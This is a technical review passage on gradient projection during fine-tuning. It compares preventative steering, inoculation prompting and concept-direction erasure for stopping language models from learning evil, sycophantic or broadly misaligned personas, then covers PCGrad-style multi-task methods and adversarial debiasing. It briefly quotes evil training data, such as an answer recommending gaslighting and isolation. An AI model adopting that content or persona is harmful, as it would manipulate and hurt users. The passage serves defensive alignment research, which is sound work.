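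Erasure can have a similar effect by accident. On the evil training text, the original model's activations had an average component of −22.9 along the persona vector, and ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 5.7. Erasure would set the component to zero, raising it by 22.9, four times as much. Chen and colleagues suspected that this is why CAFT prevents evil and sycophancy. The shift would differ across models and directions, so we can't tell from these numbers which effect dominated in Casademunt and colleagues' experiments.

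### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training text instead of the activations. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, such as "answer cruelly", and leaves it out when using the finished model. The instruction makes the evil answers easier to predict, so the weights have less to learn. Grant and colleagues chose one of three such prompts at random for each training example. The prompts lowered the average loss per token from 3.70 to 3.36 and the cosine with the persona vector to 0.0023. Preventative steering at ε = 2 raised the loss to 3.97.

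After three epochs of training on the evil text, the judge's average score for evil was 91.7 without a defense, 33.3 with preventative steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompting. Both defenses also reduced unrelated learning, so they can weaken abilities the model is meant to gain. When the same evil answers were in capital letters, the model trained without a defense wrote 99.4% of its letters as capitals on new questions, compared with 50.8% under preventative steering and 54.8% under inoculation prompting. Using one fixed prompt nearly eliminated both the evil and the capitals.

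The two defenses differ more when the model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil text, then trained it further on the same text with each defense. Compared with further training without a defense, preventative steering lowered the model's trait score by 61.0 points and inoculation prompting lowered it by only 0.7. This fits the gradient measurements, since reversing the push toward a trait can undo it, whereas reducing the push to near zero leaves the trait in place.

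### Removing, opposing and favoring the gradient

Grant and colleagues tested whether the push along the persona vector matters by editing that push directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on 4,681 evil answers to ordinary questions. For example, the answer to a question about how to help people become more open to other perspectives recommended gaslighting and isolating them.

At the output of all 28 blocks, they computed the component s of each token's descent direction (the negative activation gradient) along the persona vector. They then replaced s with one of three values:

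- 0, which removes the component and is gradient projection as defined here;
- −|s|, which makes every token push against the trait;
- |s|, which makes every token push toward it.

The forward pass stayed the same. Training lasted one epoch, and the judge scored 200 answers from each model. The table gives the average scores for evil. The rows for a random direction are controls. Runs with a defense used the evil vector or prompts regardless of which direction the experimenters edited.

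| Defense | Edited direction | No edit | Removed | Forced to oppose | Forced to favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Evil | 90.0 | 89.6 | 0.5 | 96.1 |
| None | Random | 90.0 | 90.2 | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| Preventative steering | Evil | 23.6 | 43.2 | 0.4 | 91.5 |
| Preventative steering | Random | 23.6 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 27.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | Evil | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 90.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | Random | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 2.0 |

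Without a defense, removing the component changed the score by 0.4 points, less than its standard error. Forcing the component to oppose the trait almost completely prevented it. The random direction had little effect in any of the three edits, so the result depends on the persona vector, not on editing gradients in general.

Removing the push has almost no effect, while forcing it in the opposite direction has a large one. Forcing does more than reverse the average push, because it gives every token's component the same sign so that they no longer cancel. Suppose four tokens have components of +3, −2, +1 and −1, for a total of +1. Removal makes the total 0, while forcing makes it −7 or +7, seven times as strong as the natural push. The experiment therefore shows that a strong, consistent push along this direction can prevent or cause the trait, but not that ordinary training relies on this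 direction to produce it.

Forcing the component to favor the trait made a model evil even when the training text was harmless. After one epoch of normal answers, its evil score was 97.7, compared with 0.0 without the edit. The edit also severely damaged coherence, which was 47.5 for this model and fell from 89.4 to 31.0 when the training text was evil. Removing the component left coherence at 89.5.

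The null result for removal does not rule out a delay in learning the trait. The unprotected model was already close to the top of the scale after one epoch, so a method that only slowed learning could end at nearly the same score. Scores from earlier in the epoch would show any delay, but one that disappears within 147 optimizer steps would be little use as a defense.

The runs with preventative steering also separate the effects of activations and gradients. Steering lowered the score from 90.0 to 23.6, and removing the gradient component along the persona vector raised it to 43.2. Edits along a random direction changed the score by at most 7.4 points in these runs, well below this increase of 19.6 points. Part of the defense therefore comes from the reversed gradient. But most of it remained after the component was removed, probably because the added vector changed what the later layers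 received and so what they had to learn.

Removing the component didn't weaken inoculation prompting. But the experiment lasted only one epoch, and at that point inoculation prompting was still keeping the score near 1. In the separate three-epoch run, the score reached 31.6 despite inoculation prompting. The persona direction could be involved in that later failure, which a one-epoch experiment would miss.

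### Collapse under longer forcing

Forcing the gradient to oppose evil gave the lowest evil score of any undefended run, but it isn't a usable defense as it stands. In a three-epoch run with an earlier version of the persona vector, the training loss fell to 2.03 about halfway through the first epoch and then rose to 7.61. The final model scored 0 for evil, but only because it produced strings of disconnected words, with a coherence score of 0.

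The collapse happened because the activations' component along the persona vector went from −22.8 to −859.8. Normally, when training pushes a component too far, the loss starts to push it back. Forcing reverses this correction too, so every step moves the component further in the same direction.

Preventative steering leaves the correction in place. At ε = 2, the component moved from −22.8 to −30.2 and stayed there. When Grant and colleagues raised ε to 100, it reached −862.0 and coherence again fell to 0. The correction can therefore keep moderate steering stable, but a large enough vector overwhelms it. Plain removal adds no push of its own, so it should avoid this kind of runaway, although it was tested for only one epoch.

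### Why an activation can still move along the removed direction

Deleting a component from an activation gradient doesn't guarantee that the activation stops moving in that direction, because training changes weights, and each weight change affects many directions and tokens. Grant and colleagues derived how the activation gradient relates to the activation's movement for one step of plain gradient descent.

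Let h_t be the activation at token t and J_t the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the weights that produce it. The loss depends on these weights through the activations at every token in the layer, so the weight gradient is the sum of J_uᵀg_u over all tokens u. A step of size η therefore changes the activation by approximately

Δh_t ≈ −η Σ_u J_tJ_uᵀg_u

The u = t term is the effect of the token's own gradient, and the other terms are the effects of gradients at other tokens. If an experimenter projected only one token's gradient, the gradients at other tokens could still move that token's activation along v. Grant and colleagues projected the gradients at all tokens, but this prevents all movement along v only if the matrices J_tJ_uᵀ never turn a gradient along one direction into movement along another, which in general they can.

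Consider one token whose activation has two coordinates, the first along v. Suppose the descent direction is (1, 2) and J_tJ_tᵀ has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Without projection, the activation moves by η times (2, 2.5). Projecting out v changes the descent direction to (0, 2), and the activation then moves by η times (1, 2). Half of the movement along v remains, even though the projected gradient has no component along v.

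The derivation describes an unedited backward pass, but similar mixing can happen when an experimenter projects the gradient after every block. The last matrix in a block writes directly to the residual stream, so after the projection its gradient has no component along v. Earlier matrices in the block can still change the input to the last matrix, whose existing weights can turn that change into movement along v. AdamW's rescaling can add more movement along v.

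Grant and colleagues checked how closely activations follow their gradients by taking one full-parameter training step on each of 100 evil sequences. The actual change in the activations had a positive cosine with the descent direction, but the two differed. The gradient is therefore useful for predicting the change but can't replace measuring it.

A model can also learn the trait without an initial push along the persona vector. Fine-tuning on sycophantic answers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's sycophancy score from 1.6 to 94.1, even though the average cosine along the sycophancy vector at the start of training was −0.0013, a slight push against the trait. In Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning produced a hallucination score of 99.2 although the average gradient initially opposed the hallucination vector. These measurements cover only the start of training and one direction at a time.

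Other directions could carry the trait, or later layers could learn to use a component that was already there, as in the two-layer example of re-encoding.

### Explaining the conflicting results

The experiments used different models, data and directions, so their results can all be correct. The table compares them with the two projections of weight gradients.

| Experiment | Source of the directions | Gradient projected | Role of the unwanted trait | Result |
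|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casademunt and colleagues | Activation changes in a trial fine-tune | Activation gradient | Side effect of insecure code | Most of CAFT's benefit in one model |
| *Shifting the Gradient* | Prompted answers | Activation gradient | Content of the training text | No benefit |
| Nadaf | Original model under two descriptions of the speaker | Weight gradient, two matrix types | Side effect of bad financial advice | No benefit |
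| Gilligan-Lee and colleagues | Weight changes in a trial fine-tune | Weight gradient, every LoRA site | Side effect in the main tests | Large reduction |

None of these experiments varies one difference at a time, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

The number of directions removed could matter. Casademunt and colleagues projected out a subspace, whereas Grant and colleagues used a single persona vector. If training can produce the trait through several directions, blocking one leaves the others. Preventative steering adds only the persona vector, yet at most 7.8% of the squared size of the resulting change in the gradient lay along that vector. But the number of directions can't explain all the results. Nadaf removed up to 12 directions from the weight gradient without success, while GRASP worked with one pairing per matrix.

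The source of the directions fits the results better. The two successful methods took them from a trial fine-tune on the same data, so they blocked changes that training had actually made. The other two used directions that distinguish good from bad behavior when the original model is prompted. Such a direction can control the behavior even if fine-tuning doesn't change the model along it. Casademunt and colleagues similarly wrote that gradient projection needs the directions that fine-tuning will change, whereas preventative steering might work with any vector that produces similar behavior, even one the model would not otherwise have learned.

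There is some evidence against this explanation too. The labeled direction that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested also came from a fine-tuned model, and projecting it out gave little protection after two epochs. So a trial run may be necessary but not enough. The method also has to select the right changes and cover the matrices that can produce them.

Whether the model can fit the data without learning the trait may be just as important. In the insecure-code data, the model can learn to write vulnerable code without becoming malicious in conversation, so it can still reduce the loss when the malicious direction is blocked. In the evil text, nearly every answer expresses the trait, so a model that learns to predict those answers has to learn something about producing them, even with one direction blocked. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting do better, plausibly because they supply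 some of the trait during training, through the activations or the prompt, and leave less for the weights to learn.

Nadaf's data fall between these cases, because giving reckless financial advice is already close to the broader misbehavior. Activation erasure reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while erasing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. But activation erasure also reduced the rate of bad financial advice, which the model had been trained to give, from 90.2% to zero. The judge used the same alignment scale for both measures, so a general improvement in alignment would lower both. The experiment therefore can't show whether erasure removed only the broad misbehavior or also the model's ability to act as a bad adviser.

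Another problem with comparing Nadaf's erasure and weight-gradient projection is that the erasure runs trained seven types of matrices and the projection runs trained only two, which could have contributed to the projection's failure. Projecting only the activation gradient, at the same three layers and while training all seven matrix types, would show how much of erasure's benefit came from blocking gradients.

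None of these explanations accounts for the difference between Casademunt and colleagues' two models. They trained both on insecure code and found directions for both by the same method. The models themselves must therefore matter, perhaps because zero lies on different sides of their usual activations or because their existing circuits use the directions differently.

A good next test would be to swap the directions between tasks, projecting gradients along a persona vector during insecure-code training and along directions from a trial run during training on evil text. If the source of the directions matters most, the trial-run directions should work in both tasks. If the role of the trait matters most, both kinds of directions should work better on insecure code than on evil text.

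## Multi-task learning: when projection resolves a conflict and when it moves it

The gradient projections described so far remove directions that the experimenters chose before the protected training run. In multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once, the usual projection removes the direction of another task's current gradient, so the direction changes at every step. Researchers have compared this projection with the much simpler method of minimizing a suitably weighted sum of the tasks' losses. The comparison helps show what projection can achieve when two training objectives conflict.

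### The PCGrad rule

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method as PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two tasks' losses with respect to the weights the tasks share. A gradient descent step of size η on the first task changes the second loss by about −η(g₁·g₂). If the inner product is negative, the step raises the second loss, and the gradients conflict.

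At each training step, PCGrad works as follows:

1. Compute each task's gradient separately from that task's examples in the batch.
2. For each task i, go through the other tasks in random order. If the current version of gᵢ has a negative inner product with gⱼ, replace it with gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ/‖gⱼ‖²)gⱼ. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Add the resulting gradients and give the sum to the optimizer.

Step 2 always compares with the original gⱼ. Gradients that agree stay as they are, so the tasks can still help each other.

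Two tasks with gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1) conflict because the inner product of the gradients is −1. The ordinary sum of the gradients is (0, 1), which has an inner product of 0 with g₁, so a small step makes no progress on the first task. PCGrad projects g₁ to (0.5, 0.5) and g₂ to (0, 1), which gives a sum of (0.5, 1.5). This sum has inner products of 0.5 with g₁ and 1 with g₂, so a small step lowers both losses. A small PCGrad step lowers both losses for any two conflicting gradients that aren't exactly opposed, because the inner products are ‖g₁‖²sin²φ and ‖g₂‖²sin²φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients.

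PCGrad's sum also equals 2g₁ + 1.5g₂. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, proved that PCGrad's step is always a weighted sum of the original gradients, with weights of at least 1 that can change at every step. So a developer could get the same direction at any step by weighting the losses. PCGrad can have an advantage only if changing the weights throughout training works better than choosing good weights once.

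### When conflict does harm

Even when task gradients conflict, their sum still gives the steepest way down the summed loss, so conflict alone is not a problem. Yu and colleagues argue that it does harm when two other conditions also hold. First, the gradients differ greatly in size, so the larger one dominates the sum. Second, the summed loss curves sharply upward along the step, so the dominant task improves less, and the other task worsens more, than their gradients predict.

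"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" proves that one PCGrad step reaches a summed loss at least as low as an ordinary step does under three conditions. First, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients, g₁ and g₂, must be at most −2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖/(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²). This threshold is −1 for gradients of equal length and about −0.2 if one is ten times as long as the other. Second, the curvature of the summed loss along the ordinary step must be high. Third, the step size must be at least 2/(ℓ − ξL), where L is the maximum curvature of the summed loss, ℓ is a lower bound on its curvature along the ordinary step, and ξ is a nonnegative number that depends on the two gradients.

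The condition on step size weakens the result. It requires a step size of at least 2/ℓ, and on a quadratic loss an ordinary step of that size overshoots so far that the summed loss doesn't fall. The theorem therefore compares PCGrad with a step that was too long, which a developer could also fix by lowering the learning rate. Yu and colleagues did find that the condition on the cosine usually held early in training on two simulated robot tasks, until the network began to learn the second task.

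### Where PCGrad stops

PCGrad's convergence theorem assumes two convex losses and a step size of at most 1/L, so it does not apply at the step sizes that guarantee an advantage. Under these assumptions, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the cosine between the gradients is −1. At such a point, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so projection removes both and training stops.

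Suppose two tasks share a single weight θ and have losses (θ − 1)² and 3(θ + 1)². The summed loss has its minimum of 3 at θ = −0.5. Between −1 and 1, the gradients have opposite signs, so PCGrad removes both. With small steps from θ = 3, training stops just below 1, where the summed loss is about 12, nearly all of it from the second task. From θ = −3, training stops just above −1, where the summed loss is about 4, nearly all of it from the first task.

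Yu and colleagues reply that gradients from small batches are too noisy to point in exactly opposite directions, and that they saw no such slowdown in practice. Exact opposition is also much less likely with millions of weights than with one. But Kurin and colleagues showed that these stopping points don't depend on convexity, so they can occur in neural networks too.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) has a similar weakness. It steps along the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the task gradients. It stops at any Pareto-stationary point, where some weighted average is zero and no small step lowers every loss to first order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, designed CAGrad to avoid stopping at an arbitrary Pareto-stationary point. Among the vectors within a distance c‖g₀‖ of the average gradient g₀, CAGrad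 picks the one that maximizes the smallest improvement across tasks. Liu, Liu and colleagues proved that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss if c is below 1.

The table applies each method to the two gradients above. Progress is the inner product of the resulting vector with the task's gradient.

| Method | Vector given to the optimizer | Progress on task 1 | Progress on task 2 |
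|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| PCGrad, averaged | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

PCGrad makes the most progress here partly because its vector is the longest. For its length, the average gradient lowers the summed loss fastest.

### A test for whether projection resolved a conflict

A developer cares more about the finished model than about any single step, so the natural baseline for projection is a model trained on w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ with fixed weights. Training models with several different weightings traces a trade-off curve between the two losses, and a developer can move along this curve just by changing the weights. Projection resolves a conflict only if it puts the model below the curve, with both losses lower than training on a tuned weighted sum would make them.

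Projection moves a conflict if it removes it at one step but the conflict reappears at later steps, in other layers, between other tasks, or as a higher loss on one task, which happened in the single-weight example. An example with three tasks is enough to show how a conflict can move from one pair of tasks to another.

Let the third gradient be g₃ = (1, −1.5). Its inner product with g₁ is 1, so the two don't conflict. Projecting g₁ off g₂ gives (0.5, 0.5), whose inner product with g₃ is −0.25, so removing the conflict with g₂ creates one with g₃. If PCGrad then projects this vector off g₃, the result is about (0.58, 0.38), which conflicts with g₂ again. Taking g₃ first doesn't help, because g₁ doesn't conflict with it yet and PCGrad leaves g₁ unchanged.

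No order could work here, because g₁/6 + g₂/2 + g₃/3 = 0. Since the weights are all positive, any small step that lowers one loss must raise another, and projection can only change which one rises.

### PCGrad against weighted sums

Yu and colleagues reported large gains from PCGrad. They divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, into 20 classification tasks. One shared network trained with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. Adding PCGrad to a more elaborate design raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. On Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, a network trained with PCGrad learned all the tasks in a set of ten and about 70% of those in a set of 50, while an ordinary shared network learned fewer than half in each set. These experiments didn't compare PCGrad with a range of fixed task weights, so they can't show whether it resolved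 the conflicts.

Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad, MGDA and several related methods with simply adding the task losses, each with weight 1. They also tuned standard protections against overfitting. No method consistently beat the equal-weight sum on three image datasets or on the robot benchmark Meta-World. On Meta-World's ten-task set, PCGrad's earlier advantage disappeared once they normalized the rewards in each batch, stored more past experience and added regularization. On the 50-task set, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference wasn't significant, and a run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the equal-weight sum.

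"In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning" suggests that gradient projection and similar multi-task methods help mainly by reducing overfitting. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 attributes to predict, training on the equal-weight sum of the task losses without regularization quickly brought every task's training loss close to its minimum, so conflict wasn't stopping the network from fitting the tasks. Early stopping was enough to match the other methods on new faces. The paper also tests GradDrop, which randomly deletes gradient entries where the tasks disagree about the sign. Deleting entries without looking at the signs worked about as well, which is hard to explain if GradDrop helps by removing conflict.

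Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) also tuned the weights in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained 54 small transformers to translate English into both French and Chinese, one for each combination of nine language mixtures and six learning rates. PCGrad, MGDA and three other methods all produced models on the trade-off curve that these mixtures traced. In most runs, the weights these methods implicitly gave the tasks hardly changed during training, so fixed weights could reproduce the results.

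The weighted sum did better than the other methods when one language had little data. With 41 million French examples and 610,000 Romanian ones, a mixture of about 30 to 70 gave the lowest test loss on both languages. The other methods kept the weights close to equal and did worse on new text.

Making the model larger lowered both losses. Computing a separate gradient for each task cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to about 5. A model four times as deep, trained on an ordinary weighted sum of the task losses, ran at about the same speed and moved the whole trade-off curve down. By the test above, extra capacity, unlike projection, resolved some of the conflict between the languages.

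Xin and colleagues also explain how earlier experiments could have found gains. When experimenters try only three learning rates, which three they choose affects the result six to seven times as much as the random seed does. Published error rates for weighted sums on CelebA ranged from 8.71% to 9.99%. In Xin and colleagues' own runs, the error was 9.23% for the weighted sum, 9.35% for PCGrad and 9.53% for MGDA. So a gain over an untuned baseline is weak evidence, even if it recurs across seeds.

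The main practical reply is that few developers can train a large language model 54 times, and the number of possible weightings grows quickly with the number of tasks. A method that finds a good compromise in a single run could be worth using even if a full search would match it. But the developer doesn't choose which compromise PCGrad finds, and in the Romanian experiment it found a poor one.

### Compromises that fixed weights miss

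Xin and colleagues also present a theorem that if all the losses are convex, every optimal compromise minimizes some weighted sum of them. In that case, no method can beat well-chosen weights if training runs to convergence. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Suppose the only available models have losses (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two tasks. Neither of the first two is better than the third on both tasks, so a developer might reasonably want the third. But no choice of weights w and 1 − w selects it, because its weighted loss is always 0.6, while the better of the other two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5.

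PCGrad and MGDA could stop at a compromise like this, because the two gradients are exactly opposed there. Gradient descent on a weighted sum would tend to move away from it, since the weighted loss falls toward one end of the trade-off curve. But neither PCGrad nor MGDA searches for balanced compromises, and their stopping point depends on the starting point. The balanced model also wouldn't count as resolving the conflict, since it doesn't beat either of the others on both losses. Xin and colleagues saw no sign of such compromises in the French and Chinese experiment, where every method's results fell on the curve already found with fixed weights.

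### Whether conflicts become rarer

In *Recon*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) measured whether these methods make conflicts less frequent. They trained networks on images that each combined a handwritten digit with an item of clothing, and recorded the cosine between the two tasks' gradients throughout training. They then gave each task its own copy of the layers with the most conflict and trained again.

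| Method | Cosine below −0.01 | Cosine below −0.01 after splitting layers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 12.6% | 3.8% |
| PCGrad | 12.1% | 3.5% |
| CAGrad | 12.6% | 3.1% |
| MGDA | 11.6% | 2.6% |

PCGrad made almost no difference to how often the gradients conflicted. It changes the step but not the way the tasks share weights, so the gradients at the next step can conflict again. The cosines were also very small, with only about 1% below −0.03. At that value, projection removes 0.09% of a gradient's squared length. Its update was therefore nearly the same as the ordinary one in most steps, so we can learn little from this experiment about how PCGrad handles strong conflicts.

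Recon chooses which layers to split by training the network for part of the usual time and counting how often, in each layer, the cosine between two tasks' gradients falls below a threshold. It then splits the layers with the highest counts and trains the new network from scratch. Splitting randomly chosen layers gave worse results, even though it added more weights.

The largest improvement was on CityScapes, a set of street photographs, where one task is to label each pixel and the other is to estimate depth. Splitting layers reduced the relative depth error from 116.0 to 43.2 and left labeling accuracy about the same, but made the model 14% larger. PCGrad alone only reduced it to 114.5. However, Shi and colleagues gave the two losses equal weights in the baseline and didn't tune them. Xin and colleagues found that the labeling loss on this dataset is about ten times the depth loss, and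 most of their best models gave labeling a weight below 0.2. Reweighting might therefore have achieved some of Recon's improvement without splitting any layers.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, trained small transformers to draw a grid of colored squares from a description and to answer questions about such grids. They removed the component that the drawing gradient shared with the question gradient, varying the fraction removed. Removing all of it lowered the average accuracy on the two tasks by 0.002, much less than the variation of 0.037 between seeds. Measured before each projection, the gradients conflicted about as much as they did in training without projection, so the conflict kept returning at later steps.

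Across 63 training runs with seven ways of combining gradients, the amount of conflict early in training didn't reliably predict final accuracy. PCGrad's runs ended with conflict in 64% of the parts of the network, compared with 42% for ordinary training, but their accuracy was slightly higher. As in Recon's experiment, the conflicts were tiny. The models also learned to draw almost perfectly under most methods, so there was little trade-off to improve. These results are a good reason not to measure success by how often gradients conflict, but they don't show that projection would fail on a strong conflict.

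### Language models

The best evidence for PCGrad comes from reinforcement learning on language models. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and general chat together. A rule checked the mathematical answers, and a reward model scored the chat answers. The researchers applied PCGrad either to the whole model's gradient or separately to each module, such as an attention block.

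Projecting the whole gradient and projecting each layer separately can produce different steps. Suppose the first task's gradient is 1 in layer A and 1 in layer B, and the second task's gradient is −3 in A and 1 in B. The total inner product is −2, and projecting the whole gradient turns (1, 1) into (0.4, 1.2). The tasks still conflict in layer A, where the product is −1.2, but agreement in layer B cancels it. Projecting each layer separately gives (0, 1), which removes the conflict in A and leaves B unchanged. To first order, the second loss depends only on the total inner product, so a conflict left in one layer doesn't increase that loss if agreement in another layer offsets it.

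The table gives average scores on three mathematics benchmarks and three chat benchmarks.

| Model | Method | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Ordinary mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 |
| Llama | PCGrad, whole model | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Llama | PCGrad, each module | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| Qwen | Ordinary mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Qwen | PCGrad, whole model | 58.7 | 49.4 |
| Qwen | PCGrad, each module | 60.0 | 50.6 |

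For each model, one version of PCGrad improved both averages. When Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third task for Llama, the modular version improved all three. Chat rose from 22.9 to 30.5 and mathematics from 35.0 to 36.0.

The chat averages combine very different results on individual benchmarks, though. Most of Qwen's improvement came from AlpacaEval, where the modular version raised the score from 26.2 to 59.3. Its scores on the other two benchmarks rose by 1.2 and 3.5 points. When Llama used PCGrad on the whole model, its AlpacaEval score rose from 21.5 to 48.3, but its score on WildBench, another chat benchmark, fell from 15.0 to 2.3. PCGrad may therefore have replaced some of the conflict between mathematics and chat with a conflict between different kinds of chat.

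Cai and colleagues tried three proportions of mathematics and chat data, but only for ordinary mixing on Qwen. Even with 90% mathematics, the model did worse at mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone. This makes it less likely that a better proportion would remove the trade-off, but Xin and colleagues' search covered far more proportions. Normalizing each task's training signal separately, without projection, raised Qwen's overall average by 1.5 points, compared with 4.5 for modular PCGrad. Because reward normalization affected the earlier robot results, a full comparison should tune both the normalization and the proportions.

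*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts CAGrad to training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, where one set of pairs might reward helpfulness and another harmlessness. The user gives each objective a weight. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary CAGrad can push too hard toward the lower-weighted objective, because its correction favors whichever objective is progressing least. Their version caps each objective's coefficient in the correction at the user's weight for that objective.

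Suppose the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and CAGrad's correction uses 0.1 and 0.9. The limit reduces these to 0.1 and 0.2. After the method rescales the correction to its usual length, the second objective's share is 67%, down from 90% but still far above the user's 20%. The limit therefore reduces the overcorrection but doesn't make the correction follow the user's weights.

In the reported experiments on summarization and safety with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the method achieves better trade-offs than existing methods that also train without a reward model. The convergence theorem shows that the method ends at a stationary point of the user's weighted loss, as does gradient descent on that loss, so the theorem doesn't explain the improvement. Any advantage has to come from reaching a better stationary point or making faster progress in a limited training run.

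PCGrad's guarantee also covers only a single step. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which uses the same two-way projection to train language-model agents, points out that the projection doesn't guarantee steady improvement with real optimizers or compatible gradients at later steps.

### When one task is a behavior to prevent

To apply PCGrad to an unwanted behavior, a developer can treat avoiding it as the second task. This requires examples from which to compute a loss, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. If the developer only needs to keep this loss from increasing, it is enough to project the wanted task's gradient, as *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) does with safety data.

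PCGrad removes a component only if it would make the other task worse. GRASP and Nadaf's filters remove the component along their directions whichever way it points, so they also block updates that would reduce the unwanted behavior. PCGrad also recomputes its direction at every step, so it can keep tracking a behavior if the model starts to encode it differently. A fixed direction can't do this, but it doesn't require examples of the behavior or an extra backward pass during the protected run.

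The finding that weak conflicts are mostly harmless in multi-task learning may not apply when a developer fine-tunes a model on insecure code alone. In multi-task learning, both losses are part of training, so later steps can repair damage that one step does to a task. Fine-tuning on insecure code alone includes no loss that penalizes malice. Nadaf measured a cosine of about 0.02 between the first training step and a push toward misaligned answers, so the component in that direction would account for only 0.04% of the step's squared length. But hundreds of steps with the same small bias could add up to a large change in behavior. Projection could therefore be more useful here than in multi-task learning, if it removes that bias throughout training.

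The three-gradient example also applies to projecting out unwanted behaviors. If g₁ is the gradient of the wanted task and g₂ is the gradient of avoiding a behavior, g₃ could belong to an ability that nobody is training or measuring. Ordinary training on the wanted task would have improved that ability, but the projected step makes it worse. Guarding against a behavior can therefore damage an ability even if the first-order calculation for that behavior is exactly right.

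The counterpart of a tuned weighted sum is to mix examples of good behavior into the task data and fine-tune without projection. A developer would try several proportions and stopping points, then check whether the projected model misbehaves less than these models at the same level of skill. Casademunt and colleagues made part of this comparison for activation erasure, using control runs trained on smaller amounts of insecure code.

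If the training text itself consists of the unwanted behavior, as in the experiments on evil answers, the training gradient and the gradient for avoiding the behavior point in nearly opposite directions. Projecting the training gradient against the full avoidance gradient would then leave little to learn from.

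## Projecting against the gradient of a safety or capability objective

If a developer has no concept direction for a behavior but can measure it with a loss, they can project against the gradient of that loss, as PCGrad does with the gradient of a second task. Most such methods combine the projection with something else, such as a push toward safer behavior, so good results don't show how much the projection contributed.

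### An adversary as the second objective

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell used this idea in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), two years before PCGrad, to keep a model's predictions from revealing a protected attribute such as sex. They trained the predictor alongside an adversary, a second model that learns to guess the attribute from the predictor's output. Every training example must be labeled with the attribute. If the adversary receives only the output, the predictor learns to make its output independent of the attribute. If the adversary also receives the correct answer, the predictor learns to make each type of error equally often in both groups, a condition called equality of odds.

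Let g be the gradient of the predictor's own loss with respect to its weights, and h the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. The predictor takes a step against

g − (g·h/‖h‖²)h − αh

The middle term removes the part of g that affects the adversary's loss, and the last term raises that loss. To first order, a step of size η raises the adversary's loss by ηα‖h‖², regardless of g. The table shows each term's effect for g = (2, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.25, with changes in multiples of η.

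| Update | Vector | Change in predictor's loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient g | (2, 1) | −5 | −2 |
| Push only | (1.75, 1) | −4.5 | −1.75 |
| Projection only | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Both | (−0.25, 1) | −0.5 | +0.25 |

The push alone is weaker than the part of g that points the other way, so the predictor still helps the adversary. The projection alone stops this help but doesn't remove what the predictor's output already reveals about the attribute. Zhang and colleagues add that small-batch gradients are noisy, so a predictor that never works against the adversary will probably end up helping it anyway. Unlike PCGrad, their projection also deletes components of g that would have hurt the adversary, so only the push removes information.

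They illustrated the result with artificial data. The inputs were the protected attribute r, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement u that is higher by 1 on average when r is 1. An ordinary logistic model learned the score 0.7u + 0.7r, while the debiased model learned 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The distribution of u − r is the same in both groups, so the second score contains no information about r. Deleting r from the inputs wouldn't have achieved this, because u also contains information about r. In this example, the model needs access to the attribute to cancel its effect, and erasing the attribute would remove that access.

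On census data, they trained a logistic model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and used the adversary to enforce equality of odds. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. The false negative rate barely changed for women, from 44.9% to 44.6%, but rose from 36.7% to 43.5% for men. Much of this equality came from extra errors, since the model missed more men with high incomes and wrongly predicted a high income for more women.

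Zhang and colleagues proved that if training converges, the predictor's output does not help the adversary. The proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. They acknowledge that this is usually false for neural networks. In practice, the wrong settings made training diverge quickly. To get close to equality of odds, they had to increase α with the square root of the step number while shrinking the predictor's step size.

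### SafeGrad

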